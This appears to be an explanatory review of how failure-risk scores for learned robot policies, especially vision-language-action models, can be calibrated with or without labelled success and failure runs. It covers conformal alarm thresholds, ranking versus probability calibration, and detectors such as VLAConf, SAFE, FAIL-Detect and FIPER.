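# Calibrating a robot policy's failure-risk score without labelled runs

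## What a calibrated failure-risk score is

A failure-risk score is a number, computed before or during a robot's attempt at a task, that should be higher when the attempt is more likely to fail. Many robots now run on learned programs called policies, which turn camera images, the robot's position readings and often a written instruction into movements. A policy can fail without warning when a scene differs from those in its training. An operator with a trustworthy score could stop the robot in time, or call for help before the attempt starts.

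Most scores start as raw numbers with no fixed scale. To turn one into a probability, or into an alarm with a known error rate, engineers usually run the robot tens to hundreds of extra times and label each run a success or a failure. These runs take up robot time, and the failures can cause damage. Researchers disagree about whether the policy's own data, including the demonstrations it learned from, its internal signals, and unlabelled runs, can replace the labels.

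### Policies and runs

These policies learn by imitation. A person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to produce the actions the person took in each situation. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are imitation policies that follow written instructions and are built on a network already trained on large collections of images and text.

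Most of these policies plan a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, observes the scene again and plans a new one, so consecutive chunks can overlap. Some VLA models choose each action from a list of discrete options, much as a language model chooses its next word, and assign a probability to every option. Others use flow matching, which starts from random noise. The network repeatedly predicts which way to adjust the noise until it becomes a chunk of actions. SmolVLA, the small VLA model studied in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026), takes ten such steps to produce 50 actions of seven numbers each. Different noise gives a different chunk, so the same policy in the same scene may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next. Flow matching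 also doesn't directly provide a probability for the chunk, so many of the scores proposed for these models rely on indirect signals.

A run is one execution of a task by the policy. Its outcome is known only at the end and applies to the whole sequence of actions, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a single action halfway through to succeed or fail.

### Three meanings of calibration

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a failure score "need not be a probability in the strict sense". Yet papers routinely describe their scores as calibrated. Depending on the paper, "calibrated" can refer to a good ranking, control over an alarm's error rate, or true probabilities.

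To rank cases correctly, a score only has to be higher for riskier ones. One common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another is rank correlation, which compares two orderings, such as the same tasks sorted by average score and by success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses rank correlation as its measure of calibration. The paper's score, the disagreement between two separately trained copies of a policy, reached a rank correlation of 0.71 on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. A value of 1 would mean that the success rate falls with every rise in the score.

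How well a score ranks risk depends on whether it is ranking tasks or starting positions within a task. Keller and colleagues use the same measure under the name "task-level calibration", and one of their scores reached 0.77 across tasks. The same score had an AUROC of 0.57 at picking out which starting positions within a single task would lead to failure.

An alarm needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs whose score crosses the threshold, and its missed-failure rate is the share of failed runs whose score never crosses it. Controlling an alarm means choosing the threshold so that one or both rates stay below a limit set in advance. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm for a surgical robot in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. With its best camera view, the alarm sounded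 in 2 of 80 successful test runs and detected 306 of 320 failures.

The third meaning is the one that weather forecasters would recognise. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, require that among the runs to which a policy assigns 80% confidence, 80% succeed. Put in terms of risk, about 20% of the runs given a 20% risk should fail. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the runs by stated confidence, cuts them into bins, and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and observed success rate. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

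ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |average confidence in bin k − success rate in bin k|

where bin k holds nₖ of the N runs. The Brier score is simpler. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of failure and y is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split it into two parts. One part measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the true frequencies. The other measures how mixed the outcomes remain among runs with the same score, and it shrinks as the score separates failures from successes.

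An example shows how much the meanings of "calibrated" can differ. Suppose a policy makes 100 runs. Fifty get a score of 0.1, and 5 of those fail. The other fifty get 0.4, and 20 of those fail. As probabilities, these scores are exactly right. We can compare them with two alternatives, one that doubles every score and one that gives every run the overall failure rate of 0.25.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
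|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Doubled, to 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 for every run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

Doubling the scores preserves their ranking but makes the probabilities wrong. An alarm flags the same runs if its threshold is doubled too. A threshold of 0.3 on the original scores and one of 0.6 on the doubled scores both flag the same 50 runs, which include 20 of the 25 failures and 30 of the 75 successes. The constant score is perfectly calibrated, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues observe of any predictor that always gives the average, but it doesn't help in deciding which run to stop.

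Anyone who knows how the runs ended can correct the doubled scores by comparing them with the failure rates in the two groups. Without the outcomes, you can't tell from the scores alone that they are wrong, because a much worse policy that really did fail in 20% of runs in one group and 80% in the other could produce the same scores. Correcting them without outcomes therefore requires an assumption about how scores relate to outcomes.

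Control over an alarm's error rates does not fill it. What an operator wants to know when the alarm sounds is the chance that the run will fail, and by Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky and colleagues apply to this case, that depends on how often the policy fails in general:

P(failure given alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the overall failure rate, D is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and F is the false-alarm rate. In Huang and colleagues' test set, where four runs in five were failures, 306 of 308 alarms were correct. If the alarm kept the same error rates on a policy that fails in only 2% of its runs, 44% of its alarms would be correct. The missing quantity, π, is itself determined by the outcomes of runs.

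### Two sources of uncertainty

Many of the proposed scores measure uncertainty, which the literature divides into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, as when a robot works in a kitchen unlike any in the demonstrations, and adding relevant demonstrations would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from there being several valid ways to act, and more data would not reduce it. Keller and colleagues give the examples of demonstrators who solve a task in different ways and physical contacts whose result varies.

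Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same combined prediction. Suppose two policies trained on the same demonstrations each predict whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The combined prediction is an even split if both policies assign equal probability to each side, but also if one assigns all its probability to the left and the other all to the right. The uncertainty is all aleatoric in the first case, because the policies agree, and all epistemic in the second. In the formal definition used by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference measures the disagreement between models.

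Neither quantity is a probability of failure. Both ways round the obstacle may work, and a policy may cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. A policy can also fail by bad luck in a scene it knows. Keller and colleagues ran their policies three times from each starting position. After ten rounds of additional training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same start. A score computed from the first camera images cannot predict that part. A calibrated probability can still be correct for such runs if it gives them a middling value, but finding the right value requires some knowledge of how often they fail.

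### What the data record, and what they cost

The kinds of data that might supply this knowledge differ in how much information they contain about outcomes. From least to most, they are training demonstrations, unlabelled runs, successful runs, and runs labelled as success or failure.

Training demonstrations give no direct evidence of the policy's outcomes, because a person performed them, but they already exist. Huang and colleagues' operator recorded 100 for each real-robot task, and the policy needed those anyway. Reusing them takes computing time. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) report in *VLA-FAIL* that processing the training data for one task took a little over an hour. They also point out that the data may be unavailable, for example when someone else trained the policy.

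Unlabelled runs, which a robot in service produces as a by-product, show how the policy itself behaves but not whether it succeeded. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses situations from such runs to set the threshold at which a robot asks an expert for help. Applied to whole runs, a threshold of this type can control how often the alarm sounds across successes and failures combined. This control is weak when failures are common. If the policy fails half the time and the alarm may sound in only 5% of runs, it will catch at most one failure in ten. One could allow more alarms, but would need the failure rate to know how many more.

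Collecting successful runs requires a person or an automated judge to separate them from the failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) used 50 successful runs in each simulated setting, after a manual check to remove those with unacceptable behaviour such as jitter. Collecting successes also takes more attempts than the number of successes suggests. Huang and colleagues calibrated on 19 successes per task, and on one real-robot task, inserting a shunt, their policy succeeded in 14 of 20 separate trial runs. At that rate, 19 successes take about 27 attempts. Counting the eight or so failures would have given an estimate of the failure rate, but a method that uses only successes discards them.

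Runs marked as success or failure are the most informative and the hardest to collect, because the robot has to actually fail. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many ways to fail to collect them all in advance. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that failures gathered beforehand may not resemble those that occur in new conditions. A detector calibrated without failures still needs them for evaluation. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failed runs in their test, for instance by forcing the gripper open or holding the tissue in place. Seligmann and colleagues made about 80 real runs per task to evaluate each policy.

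### How to set an alarm threshold from successful runs

Most work that avoids failure data uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate from held-out examples. In the "split" version, the runs used to set the threshold are separate from the data used to develop the score. Some papers let the threshold vary during a run, but the procedure below uses a constant one.

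1. Collect n successful runs of the policy.
2. In each run, compute the score at every time step and keep the maximum.
3. Sort the n maxima from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate a, and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold. In later runs, sound the alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

The guarantee holds if the next successful run is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all n + 1 runs wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new run's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order. The run sets off a false alarm only if its maximum lands above the k-th place, which happens with probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1), and this is no more than a. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution or on what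 the score measures.

Huang and colleagues used n = 19 and a = 0.05. Then k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new successful run triggers the alarm only if its maximum is the highest of all 20 runs, which happens one time in 20.

Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that can guarantee a 5% rate. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no run can supply the threshold. In general, the lowest rate that n runs can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/13, or 7.7%, for twelve runs and 1/15, or 6.7%, for fourteen. A 1% rate requires 99 successful runs.

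The "+ 1" in the formula matters a lot in small samples. With ten runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the correct rule gives k = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten runs' maximum scores. Without the correction, k is 9 and the real false-alarm rate is 2 in 11, or 18%, almost double the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected threshold and describes its error level as approximate for that reason.

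Even the correct rule guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over all the calibration sets that one might have collected, and an engineer has only one of them. With 19 independent runs, the threshold will have a true false-alarm rate above 10% if all 19 maxima fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. So roughly one in seven engineers who follow the procedure to get a 5% false-alarm rate will end up with more than double that rate.

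Exchangeability is also a demanding condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensors as reasons why the guarantee may not hold in use. The guarantee also covers only successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues state that their own bound concerns recognising successes, not failures. A random score could satisfy such a guarantee by raising false alarms in 5% of successes, while detecting only about 5% of failures.

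### The rival answers

The conventional answer to the question of labels is that one needs them. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues defend it for probabilities, on the ground that a policy's uncertainty about its individual actions may have nothing to do with whether the task succeeds. Four other answers compete with it:

- Successful runs are enough, according to Römer, Kobras and colleagues, whose alarm combines unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions and takes its thresholds from a few successes.
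- The training demonstrations are enough, an approach taken by *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), whose anomaly detector requires only recordings of normal performance.
- The policy's own signals are enough, whether these are the probabilities it attaches to its actions or, as in the work of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, the disagreement between separately trained copies.
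- Software can do the marking, as when Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model label videos of their runs at a cost of about one cent per failed run.

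## The view that labelled successes and failures are needed

Two packing plants might buy the same robot, running the same policy trained on the same demonstrations. Both handle glass jars that look alike on camera, but some jars carry a thin film of oil. Few jars are oily in the first plant, where 5% of runs fail, and many are in the second, where 40% fail. Any failure-risk score that engineers compute from the demonstrations and the camera image is the same function in both plants. It therefore gives a typical jar the same risk in both, and that risk can't match both failure rates.

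A more sophisticated score doesn't help. Until the gripper touches a jar, the two plants produce the same images in the same proportions, so a score's average, m, is the same in both. Its ECE is never smaller than the gap between m and the actual failure rate, so it is at least |m − 0.05| in the clean plant and at least |m − 0.40| in the oily one. Whatever m is, these two gaps add up to at least 0.35, so the ECE is at least 0.175 in one of the plants. No score has a lower worst-case ECE than giving every jar a risk of 22.5%, which is off by 17.5 percentage points in both plants. Fifty labelled runs would be enough to tell the plants apart easily, because they would contain two or three failures in the clean plant and about 20 in the oily one.

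The argument applies to probabilities but not to rankings. If jars at the back of a shelf are riskier than other jars in both plants, the same score can rank them as riskier in both. But even if an alarm had the same error rates in both plants, its warnings would be correct more often in the oily one, because failures are more common there.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give an example in which richer demonstrations would not close the gap, even if they showed the expert's choice of action in every situation the policy meets. In their two-step task, only the first action decides success. The expert always gets it right, then picks at random between two second actions. A policy that copies the expert perfectly gives each second action a probability of 50%, yet it succeeds every time. The practical counterpart is a gripper that the demonstrators open and close at random while the arm moves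 without holding anything. The policy is rightly uncertain about the gripper, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the outcome.

### What unlabelled runs can reveal

The jars illustrate a general limit. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that a predictor's answers can sometimes show miscalibration but never calibration. If the predictor answers only one question, such as "will this run fail?", its answers can't show even miscalibration, because any set of scores would be correct under some pattern of outcomes.

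An auditor can learn more from a monitor's answers to several related questions. Suppose a monitor gives an average probability of 0.3 to "the robot will lift the jar" and 0.5 to "the robot will lift the jar and box it". The robot can't box more jars than it lifts, so the two averages must together be off by at least 0.2, whatever happened in the runs. Kato applied such checks to four predictors on two public classification data sets, none of them involving robots. All seven cases that went to the final test showed a calibration error, with lower bounds from 0.029 to 0.194. But a monitor passes every such check if its answers are consistent with each other. The checks also can't detect a change in outcomes that leaves the scores the same, like the move from the clean plant to the oily one.

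Engineers might instead label runs in one plant and only record them in the next. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied this situation for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Complete knowledge of the labelled data from the old setting and of every input in the new one is not generally enough to work out a classifier's accuracy there. That also requires assumptions about the change that are strong enough to determine how outcomes depend on inputs in the new setting.

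Two common assumptions can give very different failure rates from the same data. Suppose that half the scenes in the old plant are cluttered, and that the robot fails in 40% of cluttered scenes and 10% of tidy ones. In the new plant, 60% of scenes are cluttered. Under covariate shift, each type of scene keeps its failure rate, so the new overall rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. Under label shift, failures and successes each keep their old mix of scenes. In the old plant, 80% of failures and 40% of successes happened in cluttered scenes, so 60% clutter in the new plant implies a failure rate of 50%. Recordings from the new plant fit both answers, and Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can be right in both cases.

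For the jars, covariate shift is the wrong assumption, because identical images can come with different risks of failure. Label shift is more promising if the recordings cover the whole run. Suppose that in both plants the gripper ends up empty in 90% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. If it ends up empty in 37% of the unlabelled runs at the oily plant, the failure rate there must be about 40%. The possibility of estimating failure rates this way is the most serious weakness in the argument for labels, since many robot failures leave traces that sensors can record. The 90% and the 2% still have to come from runs whose outcomes are known or from an understanding of the gripper.

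Other assumptions can stand in for labels. Some theorists link a model's error rate to how often separately trained copies disagree. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) improve one model's probabilities without labels by comparing them with those of a reference model that is already approximately calibrated. If nobody knows which reference to trust, they suggest using a small labelled set to choose one. A single unreliable labeller with unknown error rates is not enough to determine the calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example where the same labels are compatible with a true calibration error of either 1/8 or 5/32.

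An assumption that fails in theory may still be good enough in practice. Garg and colleagues' method uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. The share of unlabelled cases below that threshold in a new setting is then the predicted error rate there. On a range of image and text data sets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that unlabelled data can help track a change in the average failure rate. However, the method doesn't give a probability for each case, and with scores computed before the grasp it would predict the same failure rate for both plants.

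Checking a calibration with labels also takes many of them. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that, even with the best possible method, the error in an estimate of ECE is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

### A score from demonstrations, a scale from labels

If demonstrations can supply a ranking but not a scale, one could build the score from demonstrations and use a few labels to set the scale. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLA models.

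Their score measures how well the successful demonstrations cover the robot's current situation. For each moment in the demonstrations, they draw a fixed list of 64 coin flips, each +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict the list from the policy's internal representation of that moment. Because the flips are random, the network can only memorise them, which it can do for a moment unlike any other. If n moments give the network the same input, its best prediction is the average of their n lists. The flips partly cancel in that average, so the expected square of each entry is 1/n. A large output therefore marks a situation with few counterparts in the demonstrations. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after it.

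To get from familiarity to success, Huang, Gu and colleagues assume that at a given stage of a task, the policy is more likely to succeed from situations that successful demonstrations cover better. This assumption gives an order, with no indication of whether a particular score means a 5% or a 40% risk. For that they use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to runs with known outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β))

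Here u is either the maximum or the average of the run's scores so far. The number α determines how steeply confidence falls as u rises, and β shifts the whole curve up or down. The method learns only these two numbers from labelled runs.

For π0.5, a flow-matching VLA model, the team ran 500 trials on each of three groups of LIBERO tasks. They used 50 labelled runs per group to fit the curve and the other 450 to test it. The policy succeeded about 91% of the time, so each set of 50 contained only four or five failures. These are the average results halfway through the runs:

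| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, for every run | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear predictor trained on the labelled runs | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, an anomaly detector trained on successes | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf has the best Brier score and by far the best ranking, although the constant prediction has the lowest ECE.

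The labels were needed only to set the scale of the scores. Platt scaling can't change the order of the runs within a group of tasks, so the AUROC of 0.876 doesn't depend on the labels. The linear predictor, which learned its ranking from the 50 labelled runs, reached only 0.731. The demonstrations were therefore more useful for ranking than this small number of labels.

The AUROC may overstate how well the method works, though. Huang, Gu and colleagues defined "halfway" for a successful run by when the run succeeded, which a robot in use would not know in advance. Failed runs continue until they time out, so they probably had more steps in which to reach a high maximum score. The score was also of little use before the robot moved. Its Brier score on π0.5 at that point was 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 or so that a constant forecast of each group's actual success rate would have scored.

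The experiments don't directly show how much worse the probabilities would be without the labelled runs. The ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes, took out the step number but kept the Platt scaling. This worsened the Brier score halfway through the π0.5 runs from 0.067 to 0.088. For LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which alter the objects, layouts, tasks and other conditions, the team fitted the curve again on labelled runs from each. Refitting was clearly needed, since π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Pro ranged from 97% under one type of change to 4% under another.

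On a real robot arm, labels did not produce informative probabilities. Over 151 runs, the Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Predicting each task's actual success rate for every run would have given lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. This comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew those rates exactly beforehand, but someone who had counted successes on each task would probably have done about as well.

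The ranking was more useful. In simulation, the team sorted 300 completed runs by their highest risk score and gave the riskiest 10% a brief handover to an expert policy. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar share of randomly chosen runs got help. Using the score this way requires no probabilities, but the team needed the complete runs to choose which ones to help.

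### Learning the score itself from outcomes

Other researchers use labels from the start, to teach a predictor what failure looks like. An early example with a guarantee comes from Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, who worked with a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm grasping objects. They ran a fixed policy in N sample environments, recorded where it failed, and trained a predictor on the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's error rate in new environments is at most

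error in the N environments + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where K measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. Even if K were zero, the second term at δ = 0.01 would be 0.195 for 100 environments and 0.066 for 1,000. Farid and colleagues also bound missed failures and false alarms separately, because a predictor that misses most failures can have a low overall error rate if failures are rare. Conformal thresholds set on successful runs control only false alarms. Both guarantees depend on the new cases resembling the old ones. Here the environments must be independent draws from one distribution, so a bound from the clean plant would not hold in the oily one.

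People want to try VLA models on tasks they haven't prepared for, so a failure predictor for a single task is of limited use. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one small network on labelled runs from many tasks and tested it on others. Its input is the policy's internal representation of the situation. They found that these representations move into the same region when a run is failing, even across different tasks. A detector of unfamiliar situations could mistake every new task for a failure, and they argue that learning from actual failures avoids this.

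SAFE's real-robot tests used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in all, and held out three tasks at a time. Across the simulated benchmarks, SAFE's best version reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks without any labelled runs. The best alternative, which compares a situation's distance from past successes and past failures, reached 0.74. Simple summaries of the policy's own action probabilities reached at most 0.62.

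Two scores that don't learn from failures slightly outperformed SAFE, each on a different one of the four simulated benchmarks. On one benchmark, the variation in gripper commands across ten sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.75 on new tasks, against 0.73 for SAFE. On the other, a check of whether successive plans agree reached 0.85, against 0.84. Drawing ten samples does slow the policy down. These results don't show that ranking requires labels, although labels clearly help.

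SAFE's results concern ranking and alarms. SAFE uses a conformal method to set its alarm threshold from successful runs, and the guarantee on false alarms formally covers only the tasks that supplied those runs. One version of its score is not on a probability scale, because it sums numbers between 0 and 1 over the steps of a run and so keeps growing.

### Making fuller use of each label

A run is labelled a success or failure only when it ends, but an operator wants a probability of success throughout. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues evaluate such predictions with a sequential Brier score. At step t, the predictor takes the history h so far and outputs a probability of success f(h). The score for that step is the average of (f(h) − y)² over runs, where y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed.

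Suppose that the policy succeeds in 70% of runs that share a certain history. If q is this true chance, the expected squared error for that history is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best choice is f = q, here 0.7. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a policy's value function is its expected reward from a given point onwards. If success earns 1 and failure 0, this equals the chance of success. The predictor that minimises the sequential Brier score is therefore the policy's value function, and researchers have spent decades developing methods for learning value functions.

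One of these is temporal-difference learning. A conventional predictor learns by comparing its prediction at every step with the final label. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction at each step moves towards the prediction at the next step, and only the last one moves towards the label. For a run of T steps, the loss is

Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps before the last. While adjusting f(hₜ), the algorithm holds the later prediction fixed, using a copy of the network that it updates from time to time.

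Temporal-difference learning can get more out of the same labels. Suppose 20 runs reach a firm grip on the cup and 18 succeed. Two of the 20 reached the grip by an unusual route, and one of those two later failed. The final labels of those two runs alone give the unusual route a 50% chance of success. Temporal-difference learning first estimates that a firm grip leads to success 90% of the time, then uses that figure for the unusual route. The 90% estimate is better if how the robot reached the grip doesn't affect what happens afterwards.

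The label at the end is still needed because, without the last term, any predictor that gave the same probability at every step of every run would have zero loss, whether that probability was 1% or 99%.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the method on tasks for which the predictor had no labelled runs. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better) for the best of five simple summaries of the policy's action probabilities, for SAFE's recurrent network, which reads a run step by step, and for the same network trained with temporal-difference learning.

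| Policy and setting | Action probabilities | Final labels | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.273 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.330 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π0, LIBERO | not available | 0.172 | 0.097 |

The new training rule improved the probabilities in five of the six settings. A forecast of 50% for every run scores 0.25, and the unlabelled action probabilities beat that in only one of the five settings where they were available. That result is some of the most direct evidence that a policy's raw confidence can't serve as a probability of success. On the Franka arm, where half the runs were failures by design, the network trained on final labels also did worse than a constant 50%. So labels from other tasks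 don't guarantee good probabilities on a new one, and a predictor moved from LIBERO to the WidowX arm was barely better than chance at ranking runs.

Temporal-difference learning had a mixed effect on ranking. For the same network on new tasks, it raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA on LIBERO.

### Training the policy's own confidence

All these methods leave the policy unchanged. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) instead uses labelled runs to change the policy so that its action probabilities indicate likely failure. Godwin started with OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks and 350 labelled training runs (162 successes and 188 failures), then paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task at about the same fraction of the way through. Training made a single pass through 11,378 of these pairs, penalising the policy whenever its confidence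 was not at least 0.2 higher at the moment from the successful run than at the one from the failed run.

On 100 test runs, the original policy's confidence had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. After training, the AUROC averaged 0.74 over three repetitions. It also rose to 0.73 with the original way of summarising confidence, so most of the gain came from the training and not from the change in summary method.

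Retraining may make the policy less capable. The original succeeded in 58 of the 100 test runs, and the three retrained versions in 58, 54 and 53. The average fall of three points could be chance, but a real decline is also plausible. A failed run often contains many correct early actions, and the training may lower the policy's confidence in them. It may also discourage one valid way of acting in favour of another.

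Godwin also used outcome labels to train a linear predictor on the original policy's internal representations. It reached an AUROC of 0.64. The 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage over it runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the two may be equally good at ranking runs by failure risk. Training the linear predictor doesn't change the policy, so it can't make the robot perform worse. Godwin did not test whether either method's scores are accurate as probabilities.

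## The view that successful runs alone are enough

Some researchers calibrate on successes alone because failures are dangerous to stage and too varied to collect in full. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The gripper never picked up the nut, dropped it early or late, or the nut ended up at one of several wrong angles. A detector trained only on the drops might not recognise the bad angles as failures.

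On this view, successful runs are easier to collect because engineers produce them anyway. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, assume that engineers first test a new policy in conditions where it should work reliably. The successes from those tests show what normal behaviour looks like, and a monitor can raise an alarm when a later run departs from it. This approach limits false alarms but does not give a probability of failure.

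### Scores that need no failures

Agia and colleagues look for policies whose plans keep changing. Their score, STAC (short for statistical temporal action consistency), uses the overlap between consecutive action chunks. In one of their tasks, pushing a chair under a table, the policy plans 16 actions, carries out four and plans again, so both plans cover the same 12 future actions. Two single plans can differ by chance even when nothing is wrong, so STAC draws 256 plans at each of the two moments and compares the batches:

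D = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. Suppose that half the plans in each batch pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If plans on the same side are identical and plans on opposite sides have a similarity of 0, all three averages are 1/2 and D is 0. If every plan passes on the left at the first moment and on the right at the second, D is 2. The score at any point is the sum of D since the run began, so slight but persistent inconsistency also raises it.

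Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, can use various scores. The one that performed most consistently measures how unusual the robot's observations are, using a flow-matching network trained on the observations in the demonstrations. This network turns an observation into noise, rather than turning noise into actions as a policy's network does. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the centre of the noise distribution than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from that centre.

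FIPER, the system of Römer, Kobras and colleagues, combines two scores. The first uses random network distillation to measure novelty. A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's internal representation of an observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these lists for observations from successful runs, and its errors are larger on observations unlike the ones it learned from. VLAConf's coin flips work on a similar principle.

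FIPER's second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how scattered the policy's plans are. The policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks for the same observation. For each future step, the detector divides the space around the robot into cells and computes

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of chunks that put the gripper in a given cell. The score adds up these entropies over the steps of the chunk. If 16 of 32 chunks put the gripper in one cell on the left and 16 in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two cells are. If all 32 put it in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. Variance would be a worse measure here, because it is large whenever two valid routes lie far apart.

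FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene that the policy handles confidently should raise only the first score, and brief uncertainty in a familiar scene should raise only the second.

### Thresholds that follow the task

STAC uses one constant threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the final scores of successful runs. FAIL-Detect's threshold changes during the run, since a score that is normal during a delicate grasp may be a bad sign while the arm is moving through free space. Its alarm is set as follows:

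1. Split the successful runs into two groups.
2. At each time step t, average the scores of the first group to get μₜ.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest deviation from μₜ at any step, after dividing by sₜ, which can be larger at moments when normal runs vary more.
4. Choose h so that a share 1 − a of these largest deviations lie at or below it, where a is the tolerated false-alarm rate.
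5. Sound the alarm when a new run's score exceeds μₜ + h × sₜ.

Each run in the second group contributes a single number, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run and not to each step. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* explains that this also means only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the time steps within a run, which clearly depend on each other.

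The published recipe omits the "+ 1" correction in step 4. In the real-robot towel-folding task, the second group had 23 runs. With a 5% target, the plain percentile would be the 22nd smallest of the 23 deviations, and the actual false-alarm rate would average 2 in 24, or 8.3%.

A threshold that changes over the course of a run can also raise a false alarm when the robot is slow. If a policy grasps an object on its second attempt, its scores come later than in the calibration runs and may cross the threshold. For this reason, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold for altered scenes, where the robot's speed may change. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues also set a constant threshold from successful runs, for a score that measures how much separately trained policies disagree.

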